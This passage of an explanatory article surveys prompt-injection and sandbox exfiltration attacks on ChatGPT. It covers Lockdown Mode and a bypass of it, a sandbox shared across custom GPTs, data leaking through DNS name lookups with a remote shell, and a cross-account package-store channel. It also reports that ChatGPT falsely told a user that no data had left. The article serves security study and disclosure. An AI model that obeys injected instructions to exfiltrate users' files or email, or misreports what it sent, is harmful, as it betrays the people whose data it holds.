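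Permiso did not show files or chat text being sent out this way. The picture's address was fixed in advance and contained nothing from the conversation. Loading it might therefore not have broken OpenAI's rule, which concerns data inside an address, even though the request itself revealed information about the user. Permiso's finding matters more for phishing and tracking than for the theft of files.

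Permiso first reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce it. A fuller report on 1 May was marked as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of an earlier report, which implies that OpenAI already knew of the issue. At the end of May, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* concluded from this history that OpenAI had not fixed the problem, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced a fix since.

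People who want stronger protection can turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced for organisations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. That should close the channel discussed above, because an attacker learns nothing from ChatGPT's choice of page if the request never reaches the attacker's server. ChatGPT also stops retrieving images from the web. It can still work on uploaded files, so someone in the position of Piltch's imagined victim could use this mode, but search results would be older and Deep Research would be unavailable.

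Lockdown Mode doesn't stop injected instructions from reaching the model, and OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says that the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". Check Point found a way around it in a feature unrelated to browsing. ChatGPT can show a working preview of web page code in a chat, and a pop-up window opened from the preview bypassed the restrictions. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that an attacker could have used this to steal chat messages, and that in the desktop app the user wouldn't have had to click anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

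## Leaks from the environment that holds the files

OpenAI checks the web addresses that ChatGPT opens or displays. These checks don't limit which files a program in the sandbox can read, or stop data from leaving the sandbox by a route other than a web request. Researchers found faults of both kinds, and Rehberger reported the first in the same month as his web page attack.

### One sandbox for every chat

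*Jailbreaking GPT-4's Code Interpreter* describes a test from May 2023, before custom GPTs existed, in which ChatGPT saved a file in one conversation and the file was still there in the next. ChatGPT had said that nothing carried over between conversations.

The commenter who had helped work on the feature explained that OpenAI gave each user a single sandbox, so files from chats held close together in time could end up on the same disk. The commenter called this "a bit surprising (though it has no security impact)". That was a fair judgement at the time, because all the chats belonged to one person, who normally wrote the instructions in them too. Another commenter worried that other parts of the system might rely on the chats being separate.

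With custom GPTs, which OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, a user could now open a GPT that a stranger had written, and its code ran in the same sandbox as the user's other chats. Rehberger reported this to OpenAI early that month.

In a test described on Embrace The Red, he uploaded a file in an ordinary chat and asked ChatGPT to list the contents of `/mnt/data`. He then made the same request in a new chat with a custom GPT that had Code Interpreter switched on. The file appeared in both lists. The computer name was also the same in both chats, which confirmed that they were using one container. The custom GPT could both read and overwrite the file.

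If a person uploaded a spreadsheet of their finances and then tried an unfamiliar GPT, that GPT could access the spreadsheet. It could not access other users' files, because different users had different containers.

The test demonstrated access, but a thief would also have needed a way to send the data out. The hidden image in The Thief, Rehberger's tic-tac-toe GPT, could probably have carried a short file until OpenAI began checking image addresses that December. Tampering would not have required sending anything, so a check on outgoing addresses could not have detected a GPT that changed a few figures in the spreadsheet.

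The fault also affected people who built private GPTs and uploaded reference files to them. As soon as such a GPT ran any code, ChatGPT copied those files into the shared sandbox, where the user's other GPTs could read them. Those GPTs could also leave files there to influence the private one's behavior.

The sandbox deleted everything when it reset after a period without use, but users could not tell when it would reset. Rehberger had once been able to force a reset with a Python command, but this no longer worked. He advised users to keep sensitive files out of Code Interpreter, delete uploads when they were done with them, and be careful with strangers' GPTs. People who built private GPTs with their own files could switch Code Interpreter off. Anyone who did not need Code Interpreter could use ChatGPT Classic, which did not include it.

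He recommended that OpenAI give every GPT session its own container and scan GPTs for hidden or malicious instructions. Separate containers would remove the fault. Google's chatbot Bard already seemed to keep its chats separate. Scanning looks like a much weaker defence, because The Thief had easily passed OpenAI's screening.

OpenAI confirmed that the report described a security problem but did not answer Rehberger's later questions about its progress. He published after more than 90 days, as security researchers usually do. The only change he had seen by then was that new GPTs had Code Interpreter off by default.

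OpenAI fixed the fault in May 2024, and an independent test supports this. On 16 June, *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (2024), a blog post about exploring the sandbox, reported that a file written in one chat did not appear in another chat open at the same time. The post does not mention trying this with a custom GPT.

### Data hidden in name lookups

Separate containers keep one chat's files away from other chats, but they don't stop a program from sending out the files in its own container. OpenAI relied on the firewall to prevent that, but it had a gap.

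Before a computer can contact a website, it must use DNS to turn the site's name into a network address. The computer sends the name to a server called a resolver, which queries other servers until it reaches one that holds the records for that name. The site's owner can run that last server and see every name that people look up there. Since a name can contain text that the sender chooses, the lookup can deliver a message even if the computer never connects to the site.

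Code in the sandbox could not connect to outside servers, but Check Point Research found that it could still look up domain names, which was enough to send data to an outsider and receive replies. The gap may not have existed from the start, because *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* describes lookups failing in June 2024. Check Point does not say when they began to work.

The attack started with a malicious prompt in the victim's chat. Check Point suggested that an attacker could publish it as a productivity tip, since many people copy prompts from websites and forums. Offering it as a way to unlock paid features for free would work even better, because a victim expecting a trick would not be surprised by strange blocks of text. Every later message in the chat could then leak. Depending on the prompt, the attacker could receive the user's own words, text from uploaded files, or the model's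 conclusions about them.

An attacker could also put the instructions in a custom GPT, so the victim did not have to paste them. To demonstrate this, Check Point built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results with the patient's name on it, described some symptoms and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT gave a medical assessment as normal, while Check Point's server received the assessment and the patient's identity.

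Piltch had used his web page to request everything in the uploaded files. The doctor GPT sent only the most valuable part, which would fit in a few lines. A model can reduce a large file to a short summary before sending it, so a limit on how much data can leave, such as a cap on page visits, protects the file less than it seems to.

When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT wrongly said that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location. According to Check Point, the model treated the sandbox as unable to send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer that it should refuse or ask about. ChatGPT had also been wrong in 2023 about files carrying over between chats, and the commenter who had worked on Code Interpreter warned then that the model was "not a very good source of information about its own limitations".

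Check Point also used the lookups to send commands into the sandbox and get the results back. This gave it a remote shell, which let it operate the Linux system from outside. OpenAI does not count running code in the sandbox as a flaw, but the shell newly allowed an outsider to do so without going through the model, which might have refused a request, and without anything appearing in the chat. After the May 2024 repair, the outsider could presumably have reached only the files in that one chat.

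OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem. It finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 30 March.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence of malicious use, and Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks*, a less technical account, also found no indication of it. Neither cites records of the sandbox's lookups, which would be better evidence than a lack of complaints. Check Point also argues that companies need an extra layer of security around AI tools, and recommends its own products. That is a reason to treat its broader argument with some caution, but not to doubt the leak, which OpenAI confirmed.

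### A package service shared between accounts

OpenAI had meanwhile been making the sandbox more useful. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) described a large upgrade, released with little documentation, that let code in the sandbox install software packages through an internal OpenAI service.

This service led to another leak. On 8 September 2026 Check Point Research published Alexey Bukhteyev's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which showed that the sandboxes of different accounts could exchange data through the service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a sandbox could attach text to an item in the package store, and any other sandbox could read that text. An attacker could use one account to leave a command there. The victim's ChatGPT would pick it up, carry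 it out and leave the result in the same place for the attacker to collect.

The attack first required an instruction telling the victim's ChatGPT to look for commands. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), this instruction could arrive in a prompt the victim pasted, a shared conversation the victim opened, or a custom GPT. After that, one ordinary message from the victim was enough to trigger the attack. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question and also retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account for the attacker.

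An attacker could also reach uploaded files, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), an Austrian news report. The only sign for the victim was a label next to the answer, recorded after ChatGPT had already read the data. An address check would not have stopped the theft because the data never had to go to an outside website. It passed from one part of OpenAI's system to another, and the attacker read it in a ChatGPT session.

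OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the service out of operation. None of these reports describes a real theft from a ChatGPT user. But medianet reports that, according to Check Point, a later compromise of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, originated in the same shared service. Check Point said it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to that incident.

OpenAI has since relaxed the firewall for some uses. In July 2026 Willison noted that switching the ChatGPT mobile app from "Chat" to "Work" mode gave Code Interpreter a container with internet access. An injected program in that mode might not need a hidden channel, unless OpenAI restricts its connections another way.

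### How the attacks compare

| Attack | Source of the instructions | What the user does | How data leaves | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page, November 2023 | A page ChatGPT reads | Uploads a file, pastes an address and sometimes clicks a link | A web request | A sign that ChatGPT opened a page, or a link |
| Shared sandbox, fixed May 2024 | A stranger's custom GPT | Uploads a file in one chat, then uses the GPT in another | Not part of Rehberger's test | A sign that ChatGPT ran code |
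| DNS leak, fixed February 2026 | A copied prompt or a custom GPT | Pastes the prompt or opens the GPT, then shares data | Name lookups | A normal answer with no warning |
| Package service, closed by September 2026 | A copied prompt, a shared chat or a custom GPT | Sends an ordinary message | Text left in the package store | A normal answer with a label beside it |

Users could avoid the sandbox attacks by not using strangers' prompts, shared chats or custom GPTs. The web page attack was harder to avoid, because users who asked ChatGPT about a page would not think they were accepting instructions from anyone.

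An attacker might have been able to combine a malicious web page with the DNS leak. In Piltch's tests, a page made ChatGPT run code on uploaded files. If that code could also have sent the data out through DNS lookups, the attacker would not have needed the victim to click a link or ChatGPT to open a suspicious address. Check Point did not demonstrate this combination. By 2026, it would probably have been harder to use a web page to make ChatGPT run code, because a separate model read web pages for it.

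ChatGPT's refusals had stopped some of Piltch's attempts, but they offered less protection against the DNS leak if, as Check Point believes, the model did not detect that it was sending anything. Check Point published no success rate, so we can't say how much more reliable its attack was.

The sandbox faults were easier to repair than prompt injection. No prompt can extract files that a container does not hold or send data through a closed channel. But each repair closed only one path. Separating the containers left the name lookups open, and closing those did not close the package service, through which sandboxes could still exchange data.
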